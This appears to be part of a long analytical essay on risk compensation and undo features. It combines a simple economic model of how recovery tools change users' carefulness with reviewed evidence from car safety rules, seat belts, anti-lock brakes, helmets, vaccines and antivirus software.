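Suppose that reversing a mistake causes one hundredth of the loss that the mistake would cause if it stood. If undo reverses 99 per cent of mistakes, she would have to make about 50 times as many before she lost more than she used to. The earlier estimate of a hundredfold increase assumed that recovery caused no loss. Here the repairs together cause nearly as much loss as the mistakes that undo misses, which halves the threshold. The threshold falls to about 9 times as many mistakes if undo reverses 90 per cent, and to about twice as many if it reverses half. A slow restore can be as bad as an unreliable one, since the threshold is also about 9 if undo reverses 99 per cent of mistakes but each reversal causes a tenth of the original loss.

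The formula uses the actual recovery rate, q, but the user acts on the rate she believes in. Suppose she believes that undo reverses 99 per cent of her mistakes, so she makes ten times as many. If she is right, her losses fall by about 80 per cent. If undo has stopped working and q is 0, every mistake causes the full loss L and her losses rise tenfold.

### What users gain by being bolder

The formula counts the user's losses but not what she gets in return. Checking less saves time and trying more produces ideas, but both lead to mistakes. Let b(p) be the benefit, in hours, of working in a way that leads to p mistakes a month. The user chooses p to make b(p) − pE as large as possible. She stops taking more risk when the extra benefit per additional mistake equals the expected loss from that mistake, or b′(p) = E.

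How much bolder a worker becomes when she can undo mistakes depends on how quickly the benefits of boldness run out. Suppose a copy editor, an analyst and a designer each make one mistake a month and lose four hours to it. They then get an undo feature that reverses four mistakes in five, taking 15 minutes for each, so the expected time lost per mistake falls from four hours to one.

| | Benefit b(p), in hours | Mistakes a month, before and after | Hours lost, before and after | Extra benefit, in hours | Net gain, in hours |
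|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy editor | −4/p | 1, then 2 | 4, then 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Analyst | 4 ln p | 1, then 4 | 4, then 4 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Designer | 8√p | 1, then 16 | 4, then 16 | 24 | 12 |

The copy editor's benefit is negative because it represents the time she spends checking. She needs four hours of checking a month to let only one mistake through, and two hours if she accepts two. If her benefit is −k/p, she makes √(k/E) mistakes and loses √(kE) hours to them. A better undo therefore always reduces her losses, though by less than if she kept checking as much as before. In her case, checking less offsets a third of the saving.

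With a benefit of k ln p, the analyst gains the same amount each time she doubles her mistakes. She makes k/E mistakes and loses k hours however good the undo is, because her extra mistakes fully offset the time a better undo saves on each one. The designer keeps finding new ideas worth trying. With a benefit of 2k√p, she makes k²/E² mistakes and loses k²/E hours, so a better undo, which lowers E, raises her losses.

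All three are nevertheless better off. Each could have kept making one mistake a month and saved three hours, but made more mistakes because she gained even more that way. The argument holds for any benefit function, provided the user is right about the undo, chooses what is best for her, and bears all the losses herself. The size of an offset therefore does not show whether people gain from a protective measure, as Hoy and Polborn also point out.

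In one of Hoy and Polborn's examples, a better treatment reduces the harm from a disease by a tenth. People respond by taking fewer precautions, so their chance of falling ill rises from 20 to 30 per cent, and their expected loss from illness rises from 2 to 2.7 years of healthy life. But the burden of taking precautions falls from the equivalent of 5 years to 4.05, so the total burden falls from 7 to 6.75. They gain 0.25 years, which is more than the 0.2 they would have gained by keeping up all their precautions.

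The analyst's exact offset is a special case. Losses stay the same for every value of E only if p = k/E, which requires b′(p) = k/p, so b must be logarithmic. *Considerations on speed selection and risk homeostasis in driving* reaches a similar conclusion with a model of how drivers choose their speed. In that model, risk homeostasis is possible only under very restrictive conditions, whereas risk compensation can occur under more general ones.

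The designer has only so many hours to try ideas, so once she works at full speed, a better undo can only reduce her losses. Her losses might therefore rise when she first gets a good undo and fall with later improvements.

Undo makes mistakes less harmful, and in Hoy and Polborn's model any device that does this makes people less careful. Devices that make accidents less likely can make people more careful or less. Better brakes may give a driver more reason to pay attention, while rumble strips, which alert a driver who drifts off the road, give her less reason to stop for a rest. Some undo tools may also give people more reason to be careful. In the Yahoo! Pipes experiment, the list of past versions showed students where a working program had stopped working, which made it more worthwhile to look for the fault.

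### Believing too much in undo

Suppose the three users think that undo reverses four mistakes in five, but it has stopped working. The copy editor still makes 2 mistakes a month, the analyst 4 and the designer 16, and each mistake now loses them four hours. Compared with having no undo, the copy editor is 2 hours a month worse off, the analyst about 6.5 and the designer 36. They are bound to be worse off, because one mistake a month was already their best choice when each mistake lost them four hours.

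Undo may still help them even if it works less well than they think. The copy editor benefits as long as it reverses more than about 27 per cent of her mistakes, while the analyst needs about 43 per cent and the designer 60 per cent. The more a user's behaviour changes in response to undo, the more accurate her belief has to be for undo to help her. A user who underestimates undo also wastes time on precautions she doesn't need.

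Experience corrects a false belief slowly when failures are rare. If undo fails once in a hundred times, a user has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing it work the first 50 times. Those successes give her little basis for telling it from an undo that never fails.

However, people do not always overrate protection. In *The Effect of Product Safety Regulation on Safety Precautions*, Viscusi and Cavallo (1994) had 200 people try cigarette lighters with a child-resistant feature. The participants thought these lighters were safer, but there was no clear evidence that they overestimated the improvement. They could feel how hard the lighters were to work. Users have no comparable way to judge what an undo can recover until they need it.

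### Carrying the habit over to what undo does not cover

The same three people also send emails, which their undo can't reverse. Suppose they gain as much from speed in email as in their other work, and that without undo they also make one email mistake a month, which loses them four hours. If they choose their level of care separately for each kind of work, undo doesn't affect their emails. If they carry their new habits over to email, the copy editor still gains 2 hours a month overall, but the analyst loses about 1 and the designer 24.

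This quantifies the step that Dix and colleagues' argument depends on, from boldness with reversible actions to boldness with permanent ones. People can have a good reason to take that step, because some precautions protect several things at once. For example, a user might set aside an hour each evening to reread the day's documents and emails. Once undo has made rereading the documents less useful, she may drop the hour altogether. If she does this knowingly and bears the consequences herself, she is still better off with undo, because she could have kept the hour. She is worse off only if she acts out of habit or doesn't know what can be recovered.

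American rules requiring safety caps on medicine bottles may have produced a spillover of this kind. *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* (1985) reported no downward shift in poisoning rates for products with caps, and more poisonings from related products without them. The article attributes this partly to parents becoming less careful, for example by leaving caps off, and calls it a "lulling effect". The economist W. Kip Viscusi had estimated in 1984 that painkillers caused 3,500 extra poisonings a year among children under five. His conclusion, reprinted in the Wichita Liberty blog post *Regulations, even well-intentioned, may be dangerous*, suggests that parents take the same care with all their medicines. He thought it possible but unlikely that fully rational choices had produced so large an effect.

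The US Consumer Product Safety Commission has a much better opinion of the caps. Its *National Poison Prevention Week Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* (1993) estimated that they may have saved about 700 children. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Child-Resistant Packaging a Proven Lifesaver* (1996), a later study by the commission credited caps on prescription drugs with a 45 per cent fall in yearly child deaths from those drugs. The commission regulates such products, so it was judging a policy in its own field. It also counted deaths, whereas Viscusi counted poisonings, so the caps could have saved lives even if parents became less careful.

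### Costs that fall on others

Now suppose that each mistake also takes an hour of a colleague's time, whether or not undo reverses it, because he has already built on the faulty version. With undo, the copy editor's colleague loses 1 extra hour a month, the analyst's 3 and the designer's 15. The copy editor and the analyst still gain more than their colleagues lose. The designer gains only 12 hours, so she and her colleague together are 3 hours worse off, but she has no reason to stop if she counts only her own hours.

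If everyone in a group behaves this way, every member can lose. In another of Hoy and Polborn's examples, a person's chance of catching a disease depends 30 per cent on her own care and 70 per cent on the average care of everyone else. A better treatment again cuts the harm by a tenth, and people take fewer precautions. Each person saves a little effort, but the chance of illness rises from 10 to 13 per cent, and the total burden on each person rises from 1.45 to about 1.54. The same could happen to programmers who share a code base if quick rollback led them all to test less, and each then lost more time to the others' faults than they saved on testing.

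The share of the extra loss that falls on others therefore matters more than the total. Gossner and Picard (2005), in *On the consequences of behavioural adaptations in the cost-benefits analysis*, derive a rule of this kind for road safety, where drivers share the cost of accidents through insurance. They start with what a safety measure would be worth if drivers didn't change their behaviour, and subtract the rise in insured losses from bolder driving. The measure is worthwhile if it costs less than the difference. They don't subtract the extra risk that drivers knowingly bear themselves.

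A user can also pass on costs because she cannot pay them. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, discusses "judgment-proof" firms, which own too little to compensate the people they might harm. If a start-up worth £1 million lets its agent destroy client data worth £10 million, the owners lose at most £1 million. They therefore have reason to treat the accident as only a tenth as bad as it is, even if they know exactly what their backup covers. Trout also describes "charity hazard", in which people expect the government to rescue them. Staff may similarly rely on an IT department that always restores lost files without complaint.

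The model doesn't fit AI agents well, because an agent neither benefits from the time it saves nor bears the loss when it destroys data. The model can describe how cautious a developer chooses to make an agent, but it doesn't predict what the agent will do when it learns that a checkpoint exists.

### People who do not optimise, and losses that ruin

People follow habits, copy colleagues and hurry before deadlines rather than calculating the best number of mistakes, but they can still gain from undo. With a working undo, the copy editor's best choice is two mistakes a month, but she remains better off than before at anything up to about seven. The analyst's best choice is 4 and she still gains at nearly 15, while the designer's is 16 and she still gains at about 55. All three can make more than three times the best number of mistakes and still gain, as long as they are right about the undo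 and nobody else bears the losses. This margin narrows as the actual recovery rate falls below the one they believe in.

Rare, very large losses are harder to deal with. A calculation of expected loss treats one loss of a thousand hours as equal to a thousand losses of one hour, but a firm that survives the small losses may not survive the large one. Suppose that one mistake in 10,000 destroys both a firm's data and its backup and puts the firm out of business. If the staff make 10 mistakes a month, the chance of this happening within a year is about 1 per cent. If an undo that reverses 99 per cent of ordinary mistakes leads them to make 100 a month, the chance is about 11 per cent. The firm's routine losses may have fallen by 80 per cent in the meantime, so the owners would see no warning in its monthly figures.

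The model can allow for this by giving ruin a very high cost, and an owner who did so might decide that the saving wasn't worth the danger. But she has to notice the danger first. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks and so has a stake in the subject, cites research showing that people either round very small probabilities down to zero or greatly exaggerate them. He also cites evidence that managers underrate such risks because they hold their posts for only a few years, while the accident may come decades later. Firms in older industries that have already seen catastrophes tend to manage them better. A firm that has never lost its backups has no such experience, and it can't apply what it learns from a first loss that puts it out of business.

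## Do protected people take more risks? Evidence from roads, sport and medicine

The copy editor, the analyst and the designer offset very different shares of what undo saved them, and we can find out which of them real people resemble only by measuring. The longest record of such measurements comes from roads, where governments introduced safety rules on known dates and counted deaths before and after.

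### Peltzman and the American car safety rules

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government began to require safety features in new cars. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, these included seat belts for all occupants, a padded instrument panel, a dual braking system and a steering column that absorbs energy in a crash. In 1975, Peltzman asked whether the rules had saved lives. Using data from before the rules, he estimated how road deaths varied with factors such as income, speed, alcohol and the presence of young drivers. He then projected what the death rate would have been without the rules.

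The actual highway death rate was no lower than Peltzman's projection. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes his most confidently stated result, that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". Vrolix (2006) reports in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* that Peltzman also found that deaths had shifted from drivers to pedestrians and that accidents causing property damage had increased. Peltzman reasoned that drivers trade safety for speed and thrills, and that a safer car lets them have more of both for the same danger. His model predicted that drivers would use up some of the extra safety, but not how much.

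Peltzman's projection is the weak point, because anything else that made roads more dangerous after 1965, and that his factors missed, would look like an offset. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) pointed out that several other researchers had found large reductions in deaths among vehicle occupants. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated his basic model with richer data and found that the rules had done much to reduce deaths, with little or no offset.

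Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, extended the data to 1981 and accounted for more factors, such as car weight and the share of driving on rural roads. They found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to cancel the lives saved inside cars. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down*, thought the offset was important but could estimate it only imprecisely.

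The three re-estimates therefore range from almost no offset to a substantial one, and none supports a complete offset. According to Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), most tests of car safety policies have found some offset, but they used totals for whole countries or states. Such totals can't show whether the drivers who had the protection were the ones who became bolder.

### Seat-belt laws and people outside the car

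Seat-belt laws allow a clearer test, because a belt does not protect people outside the car. If wearing a belt makes drivers careless, these laws should increase deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

Two studies in Vrolix's review found this pattern. Britain made seat belts compulsory at the end of January 1983, and Harvey and Durbin estimated that casualties among car drivers fell by 23 per cent, while deaths rose by 7.8 per cent among pedestrians and 13.4 per cent among cyclists. They did not rule out other causes. Evans and Graham studied the American states from 1975 to 1987 and found a benefit of about 8 per cent for car occupants. In states where police could fine drivers for not wearing a belt only after stopping them for something else, deaths rose by 8.7 per cent among pedestrians and 14.3 per cent among cyclists.

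Most earlier researchers lacked data on how many people in each state actually wore seat belts. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, by Cohen and Einav, uses such data for 1983 to 1997. Places with higher belt use had more deaths both inside and outside cars. If belt use caused those deaths, the effect would be even stronger than Peltzman claimed, but people may instead buckle up because their roads are dangerous.

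Cohen and Einav first compared each state only with itself over time, and the apparent harm from seat belts to people outside cars disappeared. They then looked only at the increases in belt use that seat belt laws had caused. Legislatures passed these laws when their agendas allowed, not in response to a rise in deaths, so the timing worked somewhat like an experiment. Belt use clearly reduced deaths among occupants but had no statistically significant effect on deaths among other people.

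That does not prove that the effect on others was zero. A 10 per cent rise in belt use cut occupant deaths by about 1.3 per cent, or some 465 of the 35,000 a year at the time. Given the uncertainty Cohen and Einav report, the same rise could have done anything from cutting the 5,000 or so deaths outside cars by about 3 per cent to increasing them by about 2 per cent. The top of that range would mean about 100 extra deaths, roughly a fifth of the number of occupants saved.

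In one version of their analysis, though, laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with about 9 per cent more deaths among people outside cars. The result disappeared when they changed the form of the equation, and they could not explain it.

*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reproduced the original estimates and added 22 years of data. It found that the stricter laws cut occupant deaths by 5 to 9 per cent, according to FORRT's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, an entry in a catalogue of replications. These figures already include any occupant deaths caused by bolder driving, so bolder driving did not cancel out all the protection that belts gave.

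### Drivers who had tried both conditions

Death counts don't measure how people drive. Streff and Geller watched people drive go-karts with and without a seat belt. According to the summary in *Risk Homeostasis in Information Security* (Renaud and Warkentin, 2017), people who first drove without a belt drove faster once they put one on, but the experimenters found no difference between a group that wore belts and a group that did not.

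Renaud and Warkentin infer that drivers respond to the change they feel, even if they judge the danger badly. A person who has always worn a seat belt has nothing to compare it with. The people who drove twice may also have guessed what the experimenters were looking for, or driven faster because they had practised.

A Dutch experiment tested drivers on real roads, though they could still have guessed its purpose. ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless*, a column by one of the go-kart experimenters, describes how drivers who habitually went without seat belts buckled up at a researcher's request. With the belt on, they drove faster, followed other cars more closely and braked later as they approached an obstacle. Because they were not used to wearing a belt, they probably noticed it more than most drivers would.

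If the go-kart result applies to undo, a worker who has just been given a restore button may become bolder, while one who has had it for ten years may behave no differently from someone who never had one. Researchers who compare people who have undo with people who don't could then miss an effect that would appear if they took it away from the first group or gave it to the second. The students in the Yahoo! Pipes experiment worked both with and without saved versions, which may partly explain why their precautions changed so visibly.

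### Anti-lock brakes

Anti-lock brakes keep the wheels turning when a driver brakes hard, so that she can still steer. They performed very well on test tracks. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes a trial in ordinary traffic, designed to test the prediction from Wilde's theory that the brakes would not reduce accidents in the long run because drivers would be as willing to take risks as before.

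Researchers randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without antilock brakes, so careful drivers could not choose the safer cars. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied how the drivers accelerated and behaved in 1985 and 1986. The two groups crashed about equally often, though in different kinds of accident. The researchers identified six ways in which drivers compensated for the brakes, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating their safety in certain conditions.

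American crash data show a similar pattern. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, summarises analyses in which an apparent rise in single-car crashes almost completely cancelled the advantage of anti-lock brakes. Some researchers suspected that drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster. But crash records alone can't separate riskier driving from other causes. For example, the brakes let drivers steer during an emergency stop, and some may have steered off the road.

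### Wilde's target level of risk

Wilde's theory holds that drivers keep returning to a target level of risk. If that is right, new brakes or seat belts can reduce accidents only until drivers adjust to them. To reduce accidents for good, a government would have to lower the target, for instance by rewarding drivers who have no accidents.

Supporters of Wilde's theory often cite Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply at once, then returned to their earlier level over about a year. Wilde argues that the change made driving feel more dangerous, so people took great care until they got used to it. The initial fall is convincing evidence that people respond to perceived danger. The return to the earlier level is weaker evidence that people aim for a target level of risk, because almost any theory would predict about as many accidents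 as before on roads that were no safer.

The Munich result fits Wilde's theory better, but it also fits ordinary risk compensation. The analyst had no target level of loss, and her offset was complete too. One complete offset is therefore not enough to establish Wilde's theory, which predicts a complete offset for every measure that doesn't change the target. Evans and Graham rejected the theory because seat belts are a clear exception.

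Other critics object that the theory specifies too little. Vrolix notes that it does not explain in detail how people set their targets or how a researcher could measure one. If no one can measure the target, the theory's defenders can reconcile almost any result with it by supposing that the target moved. The theory also requires people to judge risk fairly accurately, which they often fail to do. It is hard to test, because an ethical experimenter can't expose people to real danger and Wilde himself dismissed simulator studies as a sham. O'Neill and Williams likened the theory to the belief that the earth is flat. That is harsher than the evidence warrants, since much of the behaviour Wilde described does occur. However, the evidence contradicts his claim that this behaviour always cancels the protection.

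### Helmets and sport

*Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016) tested whether protection makes people bolder even in tasks where it can't protect them. The researchers told 80 people they were in an eye-tracking study and gave each a dummy eye tracker, fixed to a bicycle helmet for some and a baseball cap for others. Each person then played 30 rounds of a computer game in which every button press inflated a balloon and earned pretend money. The balloon burst at a random point between 1 and 128 presses, and players who hadn't stopped by then lost that round's money.

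In rounds where the balloon survived, helmet wearers pressed 40 times on average and cap wearers 31. The helmet wearers also scored higher on a questionnaire about seeking thrills and new experiences, but their anxiety was no different. Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmet made people think of safety without realising it.

The helmet wearers pressed more, but this was not worse play, because people in this game were too cautious. If every bursting point was equally likely, a player would earn most on average by stopping at 64 presses, and someone who always stopped at 40 would earn about 17 per cent more than someone who always stopped at 31.

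The finding matters for undo because Dix and colleagues gave no evidence that boldness with reversible actions leads to boldness with permanent ones. A helmet offers no protection in an on-screen balloon game, so the effect, if real, would be that kind of spillover. But it comes from one experiment with about 40 people in each group, and other researchers were sceptical. A later experiment that used a different gambling game did not find riskier choices overall among participants wearing helmets. Gamble and Walker themselves wanted the effect repeated in real settings before anyone relied on it.

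The evidence from real bicycles is mixed. Gamble and Walker describe experiments by Fyhri and Phillips in which people who usually wore helmets rode downhill more slowly without one, while people who didn't usually wear one rode no faster with one on. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations* reviews one study that found helmets made no difference to speed and another that found men rode faster with them but women did not. In a third, cyclists who said they always wore a helmet got into risky situations more often, although people who take more risks on the road may also have more reason to buy one. The same review covers a meta-analysis that found helmets reduced injuries, with limited evidence of any negative effect.

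Formula One racing is a more extreme case. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and that safety changes from 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Racing drivers gain a great deal from every second saved, so they had a strong reason to trade the extra safety for speed. American football players also take more risks in protective gear, according to ISHN, but they suffer far fewer injuries than they would without it.

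### Vaccines and pills

When a vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cervical cancer, became available, some people feared that vaccinated teenagers would feel invincible and have more sex. Renaud and Warkentin recount how health authorities rejected this argument, and many now offer the vaccine to children of 11 and 12. Reviews of later research have found no sign that vaccinated young people take more risks. This would make sense if the vaccine barely changed how they weigh the risks of sex, since it protects against one infection but not against pregnancy or other infections. Families who accept a vaccine may differ from those who refuse it, so the comparison is imperfect.

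Doctors had a similar worry about PrEP, the pills that people without HIV take to avoid catching it. *Give PrEP a chance* argues that researchers have confused risk compensation with disinhibition, in which a person stops restraining herself because she no longer cares about the risk, as a drunk person might. Someone who skips a test because a rollback takes a minute is compensating, but someone who has stopped thinking about what could go wrong is closer to disinhibited, and better information about the rollback may not help her.

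Protection can also go with more care. Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh (2023) describe a study in which delivery drivers worked towards a safety target. Drivers who had chosen the target themselves also began to use their turn signals and seat belts more. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, people who wore masks outdoors where no rule required it also kept further away from others. Garza and colleagues think that choice made the difference. The mask wearers may already have been cautious people, but that explanation works less well for the drivers, because their behaviour changed during the study.

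### Four conditions that make compensation likely

In a lecture published in 2000, the injury-prevention specialist James Hedlund surveyed this research and named four conditions for compensation, which Vrolix sets out. People must notice the protection. It must affect them, by making the task easier or making them feel safer. They must have a motive to behave differently, and they must be free to do so. These are an expert's rules of thumb for judging whether compensation is likely, and they don't predict its size.

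An undo command appears to meet all four. Users see it on the screen and press it many times a day. It affects them directly because it removes the work of repairing mistakes and some of the fear of making them. Checking takes time, so a user with a deadline has a motive to check less, and usually nobody supervises how carefully she rereads a document before deleting half of it.

Other kinds of undo meet fewer of the conditions. An office worker who doesn't know that the IT department copies her files every night won't become careless because of it. A database administrator may know about the backups but need a colleague's approval for every change, which leaves her little freedom to take risks.

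Vrolix also lists factors that Elvik adapted from earlier work. One is that people compensate more for protection against a danger they were already guarding against. For example, a driver who has slowed down for a narrow road speeds up when the road is widened. The Photoshop users who copied their files before experimenting were in a similar position.

### The size of the offset, and the difference between a belt and an undo

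The offset varies, but most of the better estimates are well below 100 per cent. For seat-belt laws, Cohen and Einav's central estimate is close to zero, and the highest in their range is about a fifth. If Evans and Graham's figures are applied to 35,000 deaths a year inside cars and 5,000 outside, the laws saved about 2,800 people inside cars and led to at most about 450 more deaths outside them, an offset of at most about a sixth. For anti-lock brakes the offset was close to complete, and for Formula One drivers it was complete on average.

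Vrolix's review offers an explanation for why drivers respond differently to seat belts and better brakes. Several researchers concluded that drivers compensate more for measures that prevent accidents than for measures that limit injuries. *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997), a study of taxi drivers, found more compensation for the brakes than for the airbags. Lund and O'Neil suggested in 1986 that feedback is the reason. A driver notices better brakes every time she slows down, but she usually can't tell how much a belt or an airbag would help. Formula One drivers are an exception, since they responded more strongly to changes in their chance of surviving a crash than to changes in their chance of having one.

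Undo and seat belts both act only after something has gone wrong, but a belt limits the injury without preventing the crash. Belts cut the risk of death for people in front seats by 40 to 50 per cent and the risk of slight injury by only 20 to 30 per cent, so a belted driver who crashes may still be hurt, and her car will still be damaged. She has nearly as much reason as before to avoid crashing. Undo can reverse the event itself and almost all of its consequences, and its user sees it work each time, which makes it more like brakes. People therefore probably relax more in response to undo than the seat-belt studies would suggest.

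A larger change in behaviour need not cancel more of a safeguard's benefit. If a seat belt prevents 45 per cent of deaths, drivers would have to crash about 80 per cent more often to cancel its benefit. If undo works 99 per cent of the time, users would have to make a hundred times as many mistakes. Seat-belt research is therefore a poor guide to how bold people become with undo, and it may overstate how easily their boldness could cancel the benefit. This applies only to mistakes that undo can reverse, which excludes a sent email or a payment.

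## Do computer users take more risks when software protects them?

Undo is software, so studies of computer users should be a better guide to its effects than studies of drivers, but there are far fewer of them. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) notes that researchers have discussed risk compensation almost exclusively in connection with injuries and health. The few studies of computer users deal mostly with antivirus software. Researchers ask whether people with this protection open attachments and visit websites that they would otherwise avoid.

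### Antivirus software

Jardine (2020), in *The Case against Commercial Antivirus Software*, surveyed 1,072 people and found that users of commercial antivirus software were significantly more likely than non-users to report a cybersecurity event in the past year. The difference shrank by about 7 percentage points with each year of use, and after five years it was no longer statistically significant.

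Jardine also asked how risky people thought various email habits were. Among people without the software, those who saw more danger in the habits were somewhat less likely to report an event, presumably because they avoided them. Among people with the software, there was no such link. He takes these results as tentative support for a revised version of Wilde's theory, in which a new security product can make people less safe at first but has little or no effect in the long run.

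The survey's weakness is that it measured reported events, not behaviour. Antivirus users may report more events because the software tells them about threats. People may also buy the software because they have just had a virus. The difference remained after Jardine corrected statistically for both possibilities, but such corrections are limited by the information in the survey.

The fading is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a woman's laptop catches a virus in March, she buys antivirus software in April, and she answers the survey in December. She reports both the virus and the software, although the virus came first. Someone who did the same thing five years ago doesn't report his virus, because it falls outside the survey's twelve months. Purchases after an infection would therefore make new users look worst, which is the pattern in Jardine's data. Such purchases would produce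 a sudden drop after the first year rather than a gradual decline, but an average yearly rate can't distinguish the two.

For *Risk Compensation in Home-User Computer Security Behavior*, Pearman, Kumar and colleagues used data from their group at Carnegie Mellon University, which monitored the computers of more than 200 Windows users for over a year. They also put 36 questions to 114 of these users and to 135 people recruited online. If antivirus software makes people careless, its users should be worse at installing updates, which fix security holes in other programs.

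Pearman and colleagues found that computers with antivirus software were more likely to have system updates switched off altogether, and that people who had it were more likely to say they delayed or declined updates. Both differences fit the idea that protection encourages risk, but neither was statistically significant. The only significant difference was that antivirus users were more likely to have had viruses in the past. The test statistic implies a modest correlation of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. As with Jardine's survey, the viruses may have come before the software.

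Pearman and colleagues thought that some written answers implied risk compensation. One participant needed antivirus software because their work led them to many websites they did not fully trust. That participant already faced the risk and wanted protection from it, like someone who buys winter tyres because they have to drive on icy roads. Another liked to "poke around on the Internet" and wanted something to "clean up the stuff I get". This is closer to the argument about undo, because the participant expected the software to repair damage and seems to have browsed more freely as a result.

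The researchers also wanted to know how many people had installed antivirus software that wasn't working, since they could be bolder without being any safer. Asking users may not reveal whether their software works. In interviews for a companion study, whose abstract appears on CPS-VO, a website for research groups, people who took more interest in security did not necessarily have more secure computers.

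### Paying for security in the laboratory

A laboratory experiment avoids the problem of what came first, because the experimenters control the danger. In one experiment, participants guarded a computer system that intruders might have entered. Each check cost them something, as did every moment a break-in went unnoticed, and they could buy extra security. Participants monitored the system less well when security increased. The decline was statistically significant but offset only part of the benefit of the extra security.

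Part of that decline may have been sensible. If break-ins happen at random, on average once every α seconds, a check costs C₁, and each unnoticed second costs C₂, the best interval between checks is approximately

x = √(2αC₁/C₂).

The experimenters set break-ins to occur every 30 seconds on average and chose the costs so that checking every 30 seconds was also best. A check therefore cost as much as 15 seconds of undetected intrusion. If extra security had made break-ins four times rarer, the best interval between checks would have doubled to a minute. Checking less often would have cancelled nearly two fifths of the reduction in undetected intrusion time from the extra security. But it would also have halved the cost of checking, and the participant's total costs would have been about a quarter lower than if she had kept checking every 30 seconds.

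Such a participant would gain from being less careful, like the copy editor who checked less once she had a good undo. To show that people relaxed too much, a researcher would have to compare how often they checked with the new best interval, not the old one. The experimenters did find that participants made a clearer mistake by changing how often they checked in response to recent break-ins, which came at random. Similarly, a worker might become careful for a week after losing a file and then relax, even though the chance of losing another has not changed.

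The security was optional, and people who choose protection are often more cautious to begin with, so the experimenters expected their results to understate the effect. A more serious weakness is that the laboratory system contained nothing the participants would miss. People might guard their own photographs or their employer's accounts more carefully, with or without extra protection.

### Trusting the employer to deal with it

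At work, someone else usually provides the protection and repairs the damage. Kearney and Kruger (2016), in *Theorising on risk homeostasis in the context of information security behaviour*, describe a test at a utility company with over 3,500 computer users, all of whom had to take security training. The company sent employees a simulated phishing email asking them to enter their usernames and passwords on a web page. Of the 280 who responded within a short time, 231 entered their details. The results of a second test were no better.

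Everyone interviewed afterwards thought the company protected its email adequately. Many preferred to bank online at work because they felt safer there than at home. Kearney and Kruger suggest that this trust made people careless with the fraudulent email. They present the case as a demonstration of how Wilde's theory might apply, not as proof.

The company had no group of less trusting employees to compare with the rest. Some staff said they were too busy to investigate or report suspicious emails, which might explain the result without any risk compensation. The 83 per cent who gave their details are also a percentage of only those who responded, so the figure does not mean that most of the workforce would hand over a password.

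Two other surveys had similar results. Renaud and Warkentin describe one of 176 people by Zhang and colleagues, in which those who thought their technical protection was strong had less intention of following security rules. Zhang and colleagues called this a possible sign of risk compensation, but they measured only intentions, and their analysis suggested that perceived protection affected these by changing people's sense of control over their own behaviour. Kearney and Kruger mention a survey by D'Arcy and Green in which employees who felt well supported by their employer were also less inclined to comply. D'Arcy and Green had not expected this, and suggested that such employees leave security to the IT department. If so, moral hazard may explain more of their behaviour than a feeling of safety does.

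In *Risk homeostasis and security fatigue*, Bhana and Ophoff (2023) interviewed 12 data specialists at a large financial company who regularly handled sensitive information. They found examples of people adjusting their behaviour to the risks they perceived, and concluded that Wilde's theory is relevant to computer security. But interviews with 12 people at one firm can't show how large the adjustments were or whether they cancelled out any protection.

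*Security fatigue*, an earlier paper that appears to draw on the same interviews, describes employees growing too tired of security tasks to take on any more. Fatigue could easily look like risk compensation, because an employee who skips a check may feel protected or may simply be tired of checks. Better information about the limits of the protection might help an employee who feels protected, but it would give a tired one more to read.

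### Why the effect is hard to prove

Renaud and Warkentin reviewed why it is hard to test Wilde's theory on computer users. In the simplest experiment, volunteers would bring their own laptops, some with antivirus software and some without, and then do something risky. They expect no ethics board would approve it, because some of the laptops might be damaged. But if the experimenter lends out laptops instead, the participants have little to lose. In an experiment by Egelman and Schechter, people ignored security warnings and explained that only the researcher's computer would be damaged.

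Games avoid the ethical problem, but a player who takes more risks after receiving a shield may have worked out that this is how to win. The experiment would then measure her strategy, not how safe she feels. Real money would make losses matter more, but researchers can seldom afford sums large enough to worry people. Laboratory sessions are also short, and habits around risk take time to form.

People also judge computer risks badly. Almost everyone has long experience of traffic, but many people understand computers poorly, and even experts may be unable to quantify the danger. Bad experiences may not help much, since Renaud and Warkentin cite a study that found no change after people had suffered a security breach. Wilde's theory depends on fairly accurate judgement, so it is especially hard to test on computer users. If protected users don't become bolder, an experimenter can't be sure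 whether they are immune to risk compensation or haven't noticed that they are safer.

Moral judgement can also affect how much risk people take. Security staff call passwords "good" or "bad", so people who know that a researcher is watching may choose a strong one to make a good impression. Similarly, employees who feel safe may still behave carefully to avoid punishment for breaking their employer's rules.

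Renaud and Warkentin conclude that no experiment on this subject could be both realistic and ethical. That may be true of experiments on Wilde's target level of risk, but to test risk compensation, a researcher need only vary the protection and see whether people take less care. The map task and the Yahoo! Pipes experiment did this with undo and saved versions, without endangering anyone's possessions. Undo suits such experiments because what participants risk losing can be a drawing they made half an hour earlier.

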